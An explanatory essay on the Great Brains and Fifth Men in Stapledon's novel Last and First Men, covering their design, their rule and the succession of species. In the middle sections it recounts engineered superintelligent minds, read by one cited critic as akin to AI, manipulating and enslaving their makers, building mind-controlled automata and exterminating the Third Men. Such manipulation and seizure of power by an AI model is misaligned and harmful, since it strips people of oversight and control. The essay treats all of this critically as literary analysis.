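# The Fifth Men in Olaf Stapledon's "Last and First Men": a successor species designed by the Great Brains

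## Who are the Great Brains, and who made them?

The Fifth Men are a fictional human species in *Last and First Men* (1930), the first novel by the British philosopher Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950). An older species, the Great Brains, designed them as its replacement. Stapledon earned a doctorate in philosophy at Liverpool in 1925, taught it to adult classes for many years, and published a book on ethics the year before the novel. In a University of Liverpool biography, the librarian Andy Sawyer calls him "perhaps predominantly" a philosopher, educationalist and social reformer, though most readers now know him for science fiction.

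The novel covers two billion years and eighteen human species, starting with our own, the First Men. Its narrator belongs to the eighteenth and supposedly dictates the book to an unsuspecting writer of Stapledon's day. The book has hardly any characters. *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away* (Matthew De Abaitua, The MIT Press Reader, 2026) describes the plot as a chain of civilizations, each causing the next. In the preface to *Last and First Men*, Stapledon calls the book "a work of fiction" and "an essay in myth creation", and denies that he is prophesying. He says a true myth expresses the highest admirations possible within a culture. The episode of the Great Brains is therefore easier to read as a disagreement over what deserves admiration than as a forecast.

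### The Third Men and their vital art

The Third Men, who appear some forty million years into the story, made the Great Brains. They descend from the Second Men, a species of gifted giants who planned to remake human nature until Martians invaded the Earth. Stapledon describes the Third Men in chapter X, titled *The Third Men in the Wilderness* in the Standard Ebooks edition. They are scarcely more than half as tall as their ancestors and have six fingers on each hand. Few reach fifty, because they abhor decrepitude and prefer to kill themselves when they lose their agility. They are clever in a practical way but strangely incurious, and become wonderful calculators without ever asking what a number is. Living things absorb them most. They hunt, tame, breed and adore animals, and they also have a streak of cruelty, which they explain to themselves as reverence for intense sensation.

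The most brilliant of their many civilizations turned this interest into an art and a religion. The narrator calls this "plastic vital art", the reshaping of living things, at first by breeding and later by altering the hereditary factors in the germ cells. Every adult practised it at some level, and at monthly and annual shows the high priests judged the latest creatures and consecrated the winners.

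Almost everyone agreed that vital art was the supreme goal of life, but they disagreed, sometimes violently, about what makes a creature good. The orthodox wanted each type to be a harmonious whole, with capacities that suited one another and no harmful relics from an earlier way of life. They also treated the planet's animals and plants as a single work, so a new type must not harm any type higher than itself. Their rivals prided themselves on making monsters. Some combined incompatible parts, as in a flesh-eating mammal that had feathered forelimbs but could not fly and moved at a staggering run. Others developed one capacity to the detriment of the rest of the animal, as in a bird that flew faster than any other but could neither reproduce nor feed itself and had to be kept alive artificially.

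### The dispute over the super-brain

The Third Men had long used vital art on themselves, but only for improvements that nobody could object to. They abolished inherited diseases, improved teeth and digestion, made childbirth painless and postponed old age. They began to disagree when their world government, a council of priests and biologists who assigned each person a place in society based on heredity, set out to remake human nature.

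The orthodox proposed to keep perfecting body and mind on the existing plan. A religious party persuaded them to also breed "communicants", mediums so sensitive that they could bring back advice from the world of the dead. Another party argued that vital art enhances whatever is noblest in each organism, and that what is most distinctive in man is intelligent manipulation, the joint work of brain and hand. Because machines already outclassed the hand but nothing would ever outclass the brain, its members concluded that "we must breed strictly for brain" and leave to machinery every bodily function it could perform. The result would be "a man who is nothing but man". They could ask him to find out the truth about immortality, and mankind could "safely surrender" the running of its affairs to him.

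The governing caste objected to the plan even if it worked. They said it would produce a most inharmonious being and violate every principle of the art. In their view, man is essentially an animal, though a uniquely gifted one, and his whole nature must develop, with no faculty growing at the expense of the others.

Both sides appealed to the rule that an artist should perfect a creature according to its nature, but they disagreed about what human nature is. If man is essentially an intelligence burdened with an animal body, removing the body purifies him. If he is an animal with a remarkable gift, making the super-brain does to a person what was done to the fast bird. The narrator suspects the governors of fearing for their own authority, but he calls their arguments "cogent", and most of the community agreed with them. The brain party never defended the word "safely". Its members assumed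 that because their creature would think better than anyone else, everyone else could trust him to rule, and nobody in the chapter challenges this.

A few governors went ahead with the super-brain in secret. When they later tried to win public approval, they split mankind into two camps and caused religious wars. After some centuries of intermittent bloodshed, the breeders of communicants and the breeders of the super-brain settled in different regions, and each sect grew into a kind of nation with its own faith.

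### Building a mind

In February 2026, the year the novel enters the public domain, the online magazine HILOBROW began reprinting the next chapter under the title Stapledon's *LAST AND FIRST MEN (1)*. The reprint opens with the brain-builders' four methods: breeding selectively, altering the hereditary factors in laboratory germ cells, altering the fertilized egg, and altering the growing body. For several thousand years they produced only "innumerable tragic abortions".

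The makers' first apparent success was a brain twelve feet across. They had stunted the embryo's body and the lower parts of its brain, and strongly stimulated the cerebral hemispheres. Almost all of the body shrank to a vestige on the brain's under-surface, except for the arms and hands, which were greatly enlarged. The shoulders were anchored in the building's masonry so that the hands had something to pull against. An electric pump served as the heart, and a chemical factory fed and cleaned the blood. The lungs were replaced by a room of oxidizing tubes, and a fan drove air through these and then through an artificial voice. Two huge eyes moved about on five-foot stalks. The makers had also meant to abolish physical pain, but they failed. In his second year the child, "if such he may be called", began to suffer badly and to lose his reason. He died insane after four years, killed by the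 weight of his own brain and by faults in the chemistry of his blood.

After four hundred more years of failures, the builders solved the problem of the brain's weight by doing away with the skull. They built a round turret of reinforced concrete, some forty feet in diameter, and divided it with partitions lined with pigeonholes. Then, using a technique that had taken centuries to develop, they induced the cells of the embryonic brain to spread outwards into the pigeonholes instead of folding into hemispheres. Stapledon calls the result "this preposterous factory of mind". Attendants could enter it through a door and walk along passages between the tiers to read the gauges.

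After eight years the organism had filled the turret and had the mind of a newborn baby. He was nearly fifty before his mind matched a bright adolescent's. Ten years later he had learned everything the Third Men could teach him and concluded that much of it was folly. He was the first of the Fourth Men, and his makers expected him to live for ever.

### What the first Great Brain had, and what he lacked

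The chapter *Man Remakes Himself*, in the Standard Ebooks edition, gives the first Great Brain two instincts, curiosity and constructiveness. He had unemotional substitutes for most of the others. He could be cautious without feeling fear, and when opposed he was immovable but not angry. The closest he came to hunger was growing faint when his blood lacked nutriment. He had no sexual instinct, tenderness or feeling for a group, and the devotion of his closest servants earned them "cold approval". These are odd instincts for the Third Men to have produced, since they lacked curiosity themselves. The intelligence they had asked for came with a purpose they did not share.

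In *Posthumanism and Transhumanism in Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon* (2025), Iren Boyarkina reads the Great Brains as a parable about cultivating intellect at the expense of every other human quality, and as close to the idea of artificial intelligence.

The first Great Brain at first took no interest in the society that fed and worshipped him, but later found that he enjoyed solving its problems. People increasingly sought and followed his advice, and he eventually became autocrat of the state. The narrator admits that this is surprising in someone with no human sympathy, and explains it by a "very accurate behaviouristic psychology", meaning that he understood how people act without sharing their feelings. He handled the Third Men as a skilful trainer handles animals. He despised their religion of life, but soon learned to hide his contempt and make use of the religion. He told his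 subjects that his experiments on animals would improve all types. They helped him willingly, partly because they believed this and partly because his indifference to the animals' pain stirred their own old taste for cruelty. He wanted a healthy and harmonious population so that it would serve him well.

In a sense, the brain party's promise came true. The creature took over human affairs and ran them competently for a long time. But he valued his subjects' harmony only as a means to his research, and he would have had no reason to protect it once the research required something else.

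In his research he reconstructed the history of life on Earth, worked out relativity and quantum theory, measured the cosmos, and "casually solved, to his own satisfaction at least", the problem of good and evil and several other ancient puzzles. The qualification is pointed, because his species much later discovered that it was blind to most of what is worth valuing.

### Ten thousand brains

After some three thousand years, the first Great Brain decided to make others like himself because he needed colleagues of his own calibre, not because he was lonely. He had turrets built around the world and sent each one a cell from his own vestigial body, with instructions for growing it. He also had his servants rebuild him on a larger plan, and gave himself and his offspring a new sense.

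The Great Brains' telepathic sense came from Mars. The Martian invaders who had ruined the Second Men were living clouds, each a swarm of ultramicroscopic units that kept in touch by radiation. When the clouds died, their units survived on Earth, first as a plague and then, over millions of years, as harmless and even useful partners in the bodies of certain mammals. The first Great Brain put a specially bred strain of these units into every cell of every brain. Together with a powerful radio transmitter in each turret, the units let the immobile brains share their thoughts across the planet.

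There were eventually some ten thousand Great Brains, each specialized for its post. Astronomers sat on the highest mountains, with instruments that were partly outgrowths of their brains. Others, adapted to heat, studied the depths of the Earth, and others worked in deserts, in forests and on the ocean floor. The Third Men farmed, manufactured and fetched for them, and practised their vital art as an increasingly stale ritual. They had sunk into servitude so gradually that they scarcely noticed. Though they resented it, their masters' prestige and persuasiveness kept the occasional rebellion small.

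The Great Brains' research succeeded constantly for about three thousand years, then slowed. They could still fill in details, but they saw no prospect of a new field that might help explain the essential nature of things, and they began to feel that "though in a manner they knew almost everything, they really knew nothing". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Stapledon, Olaf* finds the same pessimism in Stapledon's 1929 book on ethics, where he argues that human faculties are hopelessly inadequate for discovering truth.

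The Great Brains could not relieve their frustration by going for a walk or seeing a friend, as an ordinary scholar might, and they did not understand why anyone would want to. They cared only about the process of thinking, and valued one another no more than calculating machines. As their frustration grew, they developed whims and cravings, which they hid from themselves with excuses. They watched their servants moving about and making love, and felt a cold jealousy that they were too proud to notice. Their government, which had been fairly just, became less so.

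### The war with the Third Men

The Third Men broke with the Great Brains over a plan to revive research. The Great Brains proposed to multiply themselves a thousandfold, which would have meant some ten million turrets, and to devote the whole planet's resources to the effort. The Third Men would have to work harder and enjoy themselves less. Earlier generations would have accepted this for the glory of serving such minds. But the Great Brains also attacked the religion that their founder had been careful to flatter. They ordered the slaughter of all useless animals, because feeding them took too many resources, and reserved the practice of vital art to themselves.

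Most of the Third Men refused. Killing off the animals, they said, would disfigure the universe and outrage the Life God. They also saw that they could win easily. Most of the Great Brains powered their blood pumps from underground generating stations, so a rebel could kill them by cutting a few cables. The handful with their own wind or water power still needed someone to bring them food. The personal attendants had devoted their lives to the brains with something close to love and could not bring themselves to turn against them, but the farm workers withheld supplies. The Great Brains armed their servants and killed so many rebels that too few people remained to work the fields. Some of the brains starved, hungry servants began to change sides, and the rebels had good reason to think they had won.

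The other breeding project saved the Great Brains. The sect that wanted communicants had eventually produced a hereditary caste of mediums, and had wrecked its own state by governing on their advice. The mediums were only abnormally suggestible, and had no contact with any other world. They were dull and passive if left alone, but vigorous and intelligent under suggestion, though unable to criticize the suggestion itself. For some centuries the Great Brains had been experimenting in secret on this stock. By adding Martian units to the nervous system, they bred from it the human automata, a variety of Third Men whose will they could control completely from any distance. The Great Brains did not have to judge what these subjects would put up with, as the first of them had done to rule his people.

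The automata fought with the best weapons the Great Brains could devise. The last loyal servants realized too late that they had helped to produce their own replacements. They joined the rebels and died with them. Within a few months the Great Brains had destroyed all the natural Third Men except a few specimens, which they kept in cages for experiments. Within a few years they had also exterminated every kind of animal not known to be necessary to human life. They kept no specimens of these animals because they had already studied them thoroughly.

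The war had at least given the Great Brains an aim. When it ended they owned the Earth, and their old sense of failure came back. Despite all their neural tissue, they were "practically no nearer the ultimate truth than their predecessors had been", according to the Standard Ebooks text.

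## Why and how did the Great Brains design the Fifth Men?

After the war the Great Brains decided that more brain tissue of the same kind would not help them. They needed a new "brain-quality", an organization of the tissue that would allow insights they were incapable of, and they hoped to rebuild themselves with it. They turned to the caged Third Men to find it. The narrator says they were also moved by an "unwitting jealousy" of the Third Men, the more balanced species that had created them.

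### What the captives taught them

The Great Brains performed atrocious experiments on captive Third Men. They kept some alive with their brains spread out permanently on a laboratory table, to watch the tissue through a microscope during different mental reactions. They drove others into bizarre states of mental abnormality. They kept others in perfect health of body and mind, then felled them with a carefully contrived tragedy. They also produced new types of Third Men, hoping for a higher kind of mind, but the results were only different varieties of insanity. The work went on for some thousands of years and slackened only because it produced so little.

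The Great Brains had always known that natural human beings valued things that meant nothing to the Great Brains themselves, and had put this down to low mental development. But to torture their captives by contriving tragedies, they had to know what the captives cared about. Over time, without having set out to, they became good judges of this and learned to tell fundamental desires from accidental cravings that clear thinking would have dismissed. The captives fundamentally valued other people, for whom they sometimes sacrificed themselves, as well as love itself, art, and the activities of human and animal bodies. In the Standard Ebooks text, the captives appreciate these things "with the same clear-sighted conviction" with which the Great Brains appreciate knowledge.

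The Great Brains had no proof that knowledge is worth having, but they saw that it was, and further thought had not changed their minds. If such an insight is enough to justify valuing knowledge, it is hard to say why it should not be enough to justify valuing love. A sceptic could conclude instead that the passion for knowledge is only one more craving, but the narrator does not report that any of the Great Brains considered this. They concluded that they were missing something, and that their poor insight into values was a far more serious defect than their limited intellect.

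The Great Brains blamed their lack of insight on having too little body and too little of the lower brain, which the Third Men had stunted to make room for the rest. They could not remake themselves radically enough to grow a normal body, so only a different kind of being could have the insight they lacked.

### The argument for a successor

The narrator says that one might expect such work to seem unattractive to the Great Brains, and then gives their reasoning. With one step supplied from a few sentences earlier, it runs:

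1. It is our nature to care most for knowing.
2. Only minds "both more penetrating and more broadly based than ours" can attain full knowledge.
3. We cannot turn ourselves into such minds.
4. We can try to produce one, and reach the goal vicariously through it.
5. Producing it will exercise all our powers and give us the highest fulfilment we are capable of.
6. It would therefore be irrational to refrain.

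The Great Brains' motive for designing the Fifth Men is still knowledge. They have just discovered that love and art are worth having for their own sake, but in their argument for creating a new species, these matter only because they give a mind a broader base. They also assume, without saying so, that a being who loves and makes art will know more. Presumably they think this because full knowledge includes knowing what is valuable, which they have found they cannot see for themselves. They never say that they want the new being to have a good life.

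The word "vicariously" also needs some defence, since the Great Brains will not know what their successor knows. A human scholar might find little comfort in that, but the narrator has already said that each Great Brain cared even for himself almost entirely as an instrument of knowing, which gives him a reason to make way for a better instrument. The coldness that made them terrible rulers also makes it believable that they would accept being replaced, at least while the replacement is only a plan.

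After this discovery, the Great Brains resumed work on the surviving specimens "in a new spirit", but the narrator does not mention that they freed any captives or felt remorse.

### Can a mind learn values by studying them?

In *A Modern Theory of Ethics*, Stapledon (1929) discusses a disagreement between two philosophers that bears on the Great Brains. G. E. Moore held that goodness is a simple quality that nobody can define. Explaining it to someone who has no intuition of it would be like describing yellow to the colour-blind. G. C. Field objected that merely recognizing a quality could never move anyone to act, because intelligence without desire has no motive power.

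The Great Brains get around Moore's difficulty by inference. They cannot see what is good about love, but they can study beings who do, and they can build another such being instead of asking for a description. Field's point applies to them better. They learn that their captives value one another, yet they keep cutting them up, and when they do act on the discovery, they act from curiosity, a desire they already had.

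Stapledon's own theory falls between the two. "Pleasure presupposes value; value does not presuppose pleasure", he writes. A mind first recognizes a tendency that could be fulfilled, then takes it up as a cause, and is pleased or displeased depending on how things go. On this view, even a mind without warm feelings could recognize a value. The body still matters, because he holds that a creature's own organism is always present to its mind and contains the first tendencies it learns to serve. A Great Brain's organism offered very few of these, apart from some faintness when its blood ran low. The novel does not give this explanation of why a missing body should cause blindness to values, but it is reasonable to draw it from a book Stapledon published only a year earlier.

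So the Great Brains can learn by study that something is valuable, provided someone else can see its value, but still be unable to see it themselves. The narrator keeps to this distinction when he calls the design "a miracle of pure intellectual skill", says that its makers were doomed never to experience what they designed for, and compares them to "a blind race" that studies physics and then invents organs of sight.

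The comparison works well up to a point. Blind physicists could find out how light travels and bends, and work out what sort of lens would focus it, without knowing what red looks like. They could also test the new eye by asking its owner what was on the far side of the room and then walking over to check. The Great Brains had no such test and no theory of value comparable to optics. They could only study the captives' reactions. They were more like a blind race that catches sighted animals, takes their eyes apart and builds better ones. That is less remarkable, and the result depends heavily on which animals the race catches. The Third Men had a streak of cruelty, and if it had passed the test of clear thinking, the Great Brains could not have known that they ought to leave it out.

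### The specification

The Great Brains planned the Fifth Men in detail before trying to produce any. The new man was to be a normal human organism with all the usual bodily functions, "perfected through and through".

| Feature | What the Great Brains specified | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | As large as the human body plan allows, and no larger | He must carry his brain about and maintain it with his own organs |
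| Body | Bigger than the giant Second Men, but not so big that its weight hampers it | A larger brain needs a sturdier body |
| Bone and muscle | Much stronger tissues, from a change in the germ cells | Ordinary bones would have to be unmanageably massive |
| Nerves | More specialized tissue, with better cells in a better arrangement | Efficiency makes up for the brain's small size |
| Digestion | New microbes that live in the gut | Easier, faster and steadier digestion saves bulk and energy |
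| Repair and ageing | Better self-repair, maturity at 200, full vigour for at least 3,000 years, then sudden heart failure at the first serious symptom of decay | A long life without decline, but a finite one |
| Senses | All the advantages of the Second and Third Men, with wider range and finer discrimination | None given |
| Telepathy | Martian units in the germ cell, which multiply and gather in the brain | Contact between minds, subordinate to individual thought |
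| Glands | Improved secretions | A stable body and an even temperament |
| Emotions | Anger, fear, curiosity, humour, tenderness, egoism, sexual passion and sociality, all "possible, but never uncontrollable" | The whole range of emotional life without disastrous excess |
| Reproduction | Rare births, easy labour and a very long childhood | A long-lived race can have few children, but both sexes need parenthood for full development of mind |

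The physical half of the plan was a series of trade-offs. The designers wanted a big brain, which needed a big body and heavy bones, so they spent some centuries inventing better bone and muscle. The Third Men, who made the Great Brains, had dealt with the same problem by doing away with the body. The Great Brains accepted the body as a limit and looked for efficiencies elsewhere, even in the gut. They had come to accept the harmonious ideal of vital art, which the Third Men had rejected.

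Curiosity, the designers' ruling passion, is one of eight items in the emotional half of the design. The Great Brains wanted the new man to keep his appetites, but they revised each instinct by changing both the behaviour and the objects that triggered it. He would have self-regard, but would prize himself chiefly as a social and intellectual being. He would have strong group feeling, directed primarily at "the organized community of all minds" instead of a tribe or nation. He would also have vigorous sexuality and an inborn aptitude for art, religion and unselfish love of individual spirits of every kind, which the First Men reach only through laborious discipline.

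In 1929, Stapledon was not much troubled by the objection that a creature designed to be good deserves no credit for it. He thought we would prefer governors who did right like automata to free but erratic ones, and would willingly give up our own freedom to do wrong if we were guaranteed to do right. He also thought a choice can follow from the chooser's nature and still be free. A man did not make himself, he writes, but "such as he is, his choice is his own". On that view, the Fifth Men are as free as anyone else.

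### Two safeguards

The Great Brains debated whether to make the new man perennial like themselves. They decided that a finite life would be "safer", because they intended him only as a transitional type and he must never be tempted to regard himself as "life's final expression".

This fits Stapledon's wider outlook. *Undertaking Stapledon* (Philmus, 1984) quotes the critic Patrick McCarthy, who explains Stapledon's "spiritual values" as values that ought to change as awareness deepens, so that merely human ones may have to give way to higher ones. But the safeguard looks weak as engineering. Mortal individuals know that they will die, but they can still believe that nothing better will ever follow their species. Death does ensure turnover, so no single mind can hold a position for ever.

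The other safeguard concerns telepathy. The designers wanted every area of the brain to be sensitive to radiation and the whole brain to transmit strongly, but they took care to keep telepathy subordinate so that nobody would become "a mere resonator of the herd". The Martians had shown the danger. According to the narrator, telepathy had given them a true group mind, but it was inferior to their individual minds because whatever was distinctive in a Martian at his best contributed nothing to it. The human automata, which the Great Brains had made themselves, were another example of the danger. Stapledon was still occupied with the underlying problem nearly twenty years later. *Personality and Liberty* (Stapledon, 1949) describes the cult of individuality and the cult of society as "two rival passions", each prone to extravagance.

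The narrator does not explain how the designers kept telepathy subordinate, or mention any safeguard for the designers themselves. Although they knew how to build a telepathic slave, nothing in the plan makes the new man obey them, like them or keep them alive. Perhaps they thought that they could not control a being meant to surpass them. Or they may have failed to imagine the quarrel that later came.

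### Making the first pair

The preliminary specifications alone took many centuries of research and calculation. Some thousands of years of experiment followed, in which the Great Brains mostly found out which methods did not work. They neglected the project for whole epochs, and several times they stopped because they disagreed about policy. Once they fought over it, and one party attacked the other with chemicals, microbes and armies of human automata. The narrator does not say what the disagreement was about, but the conflict is striking because the Great Brains were telepaths who shared a single ruling passion and had agreed on a detailed plan.

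The Great Brains eventually produced two individuals "almost precisely" of the type they had designed. The two were identical twins of opposite sexes, developed in the laboratory from a single fertilized ovum, and the narrator calls them the Adam and Eve of the new species.

The Fifth Men were on average more than twice as tall as the First Men, with legs so massive that they stood "like columns of masonry". Their thumb and forefinger formed a powerful vice, and for precise work the sixth finger divided at its tip into two tiny fingers and a thumb. They were hairless except for eyebrows and a thick cap of hair on the head, and their brown skin kept their temperature steady without clothes, both in the tropics and near the Arctic. Their brain capacity was twice that of the Second Men, though the head was not large for the body.

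The Great Brains did not design the twins' faces, which they thought unimportant. They left them to "the play of biological forces", and this turned out well. The twins had immense violet eyes, strong and mobile features, and an expression that no human face had worn before. The omission shows the limits of the Great Brains' understanding. They had worked out that people love one another and had planned for it in detail, but had not realised that people who love one another look at each other's faces.

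### Balance in Stapledon's ethics

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds the philosophical basis of Stapledon's fiction in his 1929 book, including the ideas that fulfilling one's capacities is good in itself and that nobody can do so without a community. Stapledon argues there that "good" means the fulfilment of some tendency or capacity, and "better" means more such fulfilment. He measures fulfilment by what a creature does and becomes, and treats how satisfied it feels as secondary.

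To separate the two, he imagines a world whose inhabitants have no impulse except to play games. The games are varied and difficult enough to tax everyone's intelligence fully, and everyone is perfectly satisfied. He still thinks they have missed the good, because they ignore so much of the universe, but he admits that a logical ground for this conviction is "very hard to find". The Great Brains in their successful period pursued knowledge, which is a worthier object than a game, but they too were fully occupied and content while they missed most of what is valuable. Elsewhere in the book he says that every human ideal contains some true judgments of value, but that people tend to build a whole system on one of them and neglect others of equal importance.

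He later accused H. G. Wells of this mistake in a review of Wells's novel *Star Begotten*, published in the *London Mercury* for June 1937 (Ketterer 2009, *The "Martianized" H.G. Wells?*). In the novel, people come to suspect that Martians are using cosmic rays to alter human chromosomes, and one character announces the arrival of a new sort of mind that thinks more simply, clearly and powerfully. Raven (2026), in *this age of muddles and passions*, reproduces the review's central complaint from De Abaitua's essay for The MIT Press Reader: Wells idealizes a scientific mood left over from the nineteenth century and takes it for "the essence of the truly human adult mentality". The Great Brains have only this scientific mood.

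Stapledon seems to have dramatized the fault in the Great Brains before he criticized it in Wells, since his review came seven years after the novel. Wells had imagined a huge-headed "Man of the Year Million" as early as 1893, but the Great Brains may not be a reply to him. Philmus notes Stapledon's claim that before 1936 he had read none of Wells's fiction except "The Star" and *The War of the Worlds*.

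The part about community is even closer to the plan for the Fifth Men. Stapledon writes that a man alone on the moon would lack companionship, loyalty and love, fulfilments that exist only between people. He wants each mind to be "ingredient in every other", which the Fifth Men's telepathy makes almost literal. He also calls for research into producing "higher individuals", with a wider and deeper understanding and a more generous will, and for an end to producing people he considers physically or mentally defective. Modern readers will recognize the second demand as eugenics, and it is part of the same programme as the first.

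The same chapter, however, contains a strong objection to the Great Brains' methods. People who already exist, he says, are "no less members of the real than whatever beings are to come", and even the ultimate perfection of the race does not excuse simply neglecting their needs. He allows that higher needs may sometimes override lower ones, and that it is often hard to know how much the present should give up for the future. The Great Brains never considered how much the Third Men they kept in cages should have to give up.

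## What happened when the Fifth Men took over from their makers?

The Great Brains set out to produce "their own supplanters" but ended up at war with them. The narrator covers the handover in a single sentence of about 150 words in the Standard Ebooks text. At first the Great Brains earnestly fostered the population descended from the original twins. The Fifth Men then asserted their independence. The Great Brains "failed piteously" to understand how their creatures thought and felt, and tried to tyrannize over them. For a while the planet held two hostile communities. In the war that followed, the Fifth Men exterminated the human automata and starved the Great Brains or blew them to pieces. The war also decimated the Fifth Men and plunged them into barbarism, so they had to rebuild civilization from its foundations.

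The narrator does not say what the quarrel was about, but the Great Brains' argument for a successor suggests an answer. They had reason to build a species better at acquiring knowledge, but that gave them no reason to hand anything over to it. They had settled the Fifth Man's digestion and lifespan, but Stapledon mentions no decision about who would control the power stations, the farms or the automata once he had grown up. They had also called him a transitional type, which sounds as if they expected to supervise the next one. And they had little practice in living with equals of another kind, so they probably saw a Fifth Man who preferred music to research as defective.

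### The mature culture

At their height the Fifth Men numbered about ten billion. They lived in enormous pylons separated by farmland, parks and wilderness. Atomic power and self-regulating machinery did the drudgery. The narrator calls each person a multimillionaire, because he had so many machines at his disposal, and also "a penniless friar", because he had no economic control over anyone else. As far as the narrator reports, the Great Brains' specification did not cover economic life, so the Fifth Men worked that out for themselves.

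The safeguard on telepathy worked. Each person could shut everyone else out of all or part of his thinking, and no group mind formed. People settled disagreements by a patient "laying of mind to mind" until they found where the difference had started. They kept speech only as an art. Everyone knew everyone else on Earth at least as a face, a name or the holder of some office, which the narrator admits will seem incredible.

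The Fifth Men also set aside a whole continent, from the tropics to the Arctic, as wilderness. People of all ages went to this Wild Continent for years at a time to hunt and farm with tools of flint and bone. They often dreaded going, and many died there, since the Fifth Men had stocked it with formidable carnivores of their own design. They thought the deaths worthwhile for the race, because a decade in the wild invigorated and enlightened people who otherwise spent three thousand years on art and science. The Great Brains had designed them to be balanced, with a capacity for bodily life, but they still had to make deliberate arrangements to use it.

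The Fifth Men's science bore out the assumption of the Great Brains, by then long dead, that a more broadly based mind would know more. The Fifth Men had to rebuild their physics several times, and finally arrived at a "psychophysics" in which the basic concepts of psychology had a physical meaning and those of physics a psychological one. They found that the most fundamental relations in the physical universe were of the same nature as the principles of art, which a mind with no feeling for art would presumably have missed. Because Stapledon invented this universe, the discovery is not evidence about the real one.

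### Where the Fifth Men overruled their makers

The Fifth Men condemned the Great Brains for killing off the animals, which they thought "blind intellectualism had murdered". They designed new species to replace the lost animals and tried to reconstruct the lives of the old ones. Standard Ebooks' *The Last Terrestrials* lists the brontosaurus, the hippopotamus, the chimpanzee and the Englishman among the subjects of these reconstructions.

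They also extended their lifespan from the three thousand years the Great Brains had given them to fifty thousand for later generations, because they thought the full exercise of human capacity required it. By then they could have made themselves immortal, but they refused because they believed immortality would lead to "spiritual disaster". They felt bereavement keenly, since they lived long enough to become fully intimate with many people and then lost them. In their primitive phase they had believed in an afterlife, but they came to find the belief improbable and even ignoble. They trained themselves to admire the life of the race above any person in it, and they found an unexpected beauty in the fact that individuals die.

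So the Fifth Men agreed with their makers that life should be finite, but for a different reason. That reason looks shaky by their makers' standard, which was whether someone sees clearly that a thing is good. A party among the Fifth Men later argued that nobody had "direct vision of evanescence as in itself an excellence", and that people revered it because they were convinced the universe must be noble and could see that everything in it passes away. If so, the Fifth Men may have turned down immortality out of loyalty to their theory that the universe is noble.

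### The quarrel over the past

That criticism came up in a dispute that nearly destroyed the Fifth Men. Some obscure biological facts suggested that past events still exist in some way, and that living minds might reach them. The orthodox, who had built their culture on admiring a universe that is always vanishing, found this idea vulgar and impertinent. Their opponents wanted to settle the question with evidence. The orthodox broke off all telepathic contact with them and planned to destroy them. At the last moment common sense prevailed and the research went ahead. The narrator thinks a war would have finished the species, because it could never have recovered from the shame.

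Stapledon says earlier that the Fifth Men had no lasting or radical conflicts, because telepathic discussion could always resolve them. But discussion works only if both sides stay in contact, and each person could shut the others out at will, an ability that also protected individuals from the herd.

The research was cruel. The Fifth Men bred a child for the purpose, controlled the growth of his brain, and put him into a trance. He came out shattered. After some months of rest they put him under again "in spite of his entreaties", and he began to describe little red people living in a squat white tower. They were the attendants of a Great Brain. He died before he had finished. Later explorers went mad, became paralysed and died within months, until the Fifth Men produced a type of brain that could stand the strain. The Great Brains had treated their captives in much the same way, but they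 could not feel what was wrong with it, while the Fifth Men did this research despite having been designed to feel tenderness and love.

Eventually all the Fifth Men could safely enter the minds of the dead, and they despaired. Past suffering had seemed to be over when the past seemed to be gone, but now it was everlasting. Some explorers came back convinced that all the joy in history could not make up for the agony of one tortured person. Lovers became ashamed of their happiness. The species' well-balanced temperament did not protect it, because this misery came from the unselfish love that the Great Brains had also designed into it.

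### The extermination on Venus

The Fifth Men were still in this mood when they noticed that the moon was drawing closer to the Earth. In less than ten million years it would break up, and the heat of the falling fragments would make the surface uninhabitable. They never learned the cause. In Standard Ebooks' *The Last Men*, the narrator explains that minds affect the motion of planets and that the spiritual development of the Fifth Men had dragged the moon from its orbit.

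The Fifth Men could move to another planet only by changing it or by changing themselves. They found the idea of changing themselves "repugnant", because a being made for Mars or Venus would probably lack their "brilliant and harmonious constitution". They therefore decided to change Venus, a hot planet almost entirely covered by ocean, with no free oxygen. They planted specially designed vegetation and built stations to split the seawater into hydrogen and oxygen.

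Then the stations began to blow up. The ocean was full of life that ran on radioactive atoms, and one species, about the size and shape of a swordfish, had cities, machinery and apparently a language. These natives were destroying the stations to defend their water. The Fifth Men tried to negotiate and failed completely. It troubled them that they were about to do what the Martians had once done to humanity, but they persuaded themselves to go on. They sent a fleet of submarines to kill every native creature in the ocean.

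The Fifth Men's best reason for the migration was survival, since they said humanity would be destroyed without it. But this was true only because they had already refused to change themselves. The Great Brains had at least planned for a very different kind of being to take their place. They had given the Fifth Men a finite life so that they would never think themselves life's final expression, yet the Fifth Men would not give up their own form even to spare another people.

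The Fifth Men killed the natives of Venus so that the human race and its culture would continue. Many people would find that an important aim, but it was not self-defence, because nobody alive when the danger was discovered would have lived to see the moon fall. To fit on Venus, the Fifth Men planned to reduce their population to a hundredth of its size by keeping births well below deaths. If they had carried that policy further, the Earth would have been empty before the moon fell, and nobody on either planet would have died violently.

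The Fifth Men's second argument was that the natives were inferior. They admitted that the natives might be so far superior that humans could not tell, but replied that the same could be true of jellyfish, and that they had to judge on the available evidence. That evidence was poor, because they had watched the natives make war, manufacture things and then neglect them, and sometimes gather in threes to tear one another to pieces, but understood almost none of it. The Great Brains had once wrongly looked down on the Third Men on similar grounds. Even if the Fifth Men judged correctly, they would still have needed to explain why a higher mind may kill a lower one.

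C. S. Lewis attacked this kind of reasoning. In a letter of December 1938, printed in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *C.S. Lewis’ 1st SciFi Fan Letters* (2019), he says that *Last and First Men* and an essay by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane spurred him to write his space novel, *Out of the Silent Planet*, and that both had a "desperately immoral outlook". In the novel, the villain Weston tells the Martians that humans may supersede them by "the right of the higher". The Space Review connects this speech with Lewis's horror at Stapledon's book. Lewis does not mention the killing on Venus in the letter, but it fits Weston's principle closely. Unlike Weston, who has no doubts, the Fifth Men have many.

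The Fifth Men also argued that the natives were doomed anyway, since the radioactive atoms they lived on were running out. The natives could have used the same argument to excuse killing the Fifth Men, who were about to lose their own planet. Finally, the Fifth Men appealed to mercy. Oxygen from their stations was dissolving in the sea and slowly burning the natives' tissues, and would have wiped them out within a few thousand years, so the Fifth Men decided to kill them quickly. This may well have been kinder than letting them die slowly, but the Fifth Men had decided to keep producing the oxygen that was killing the natives.

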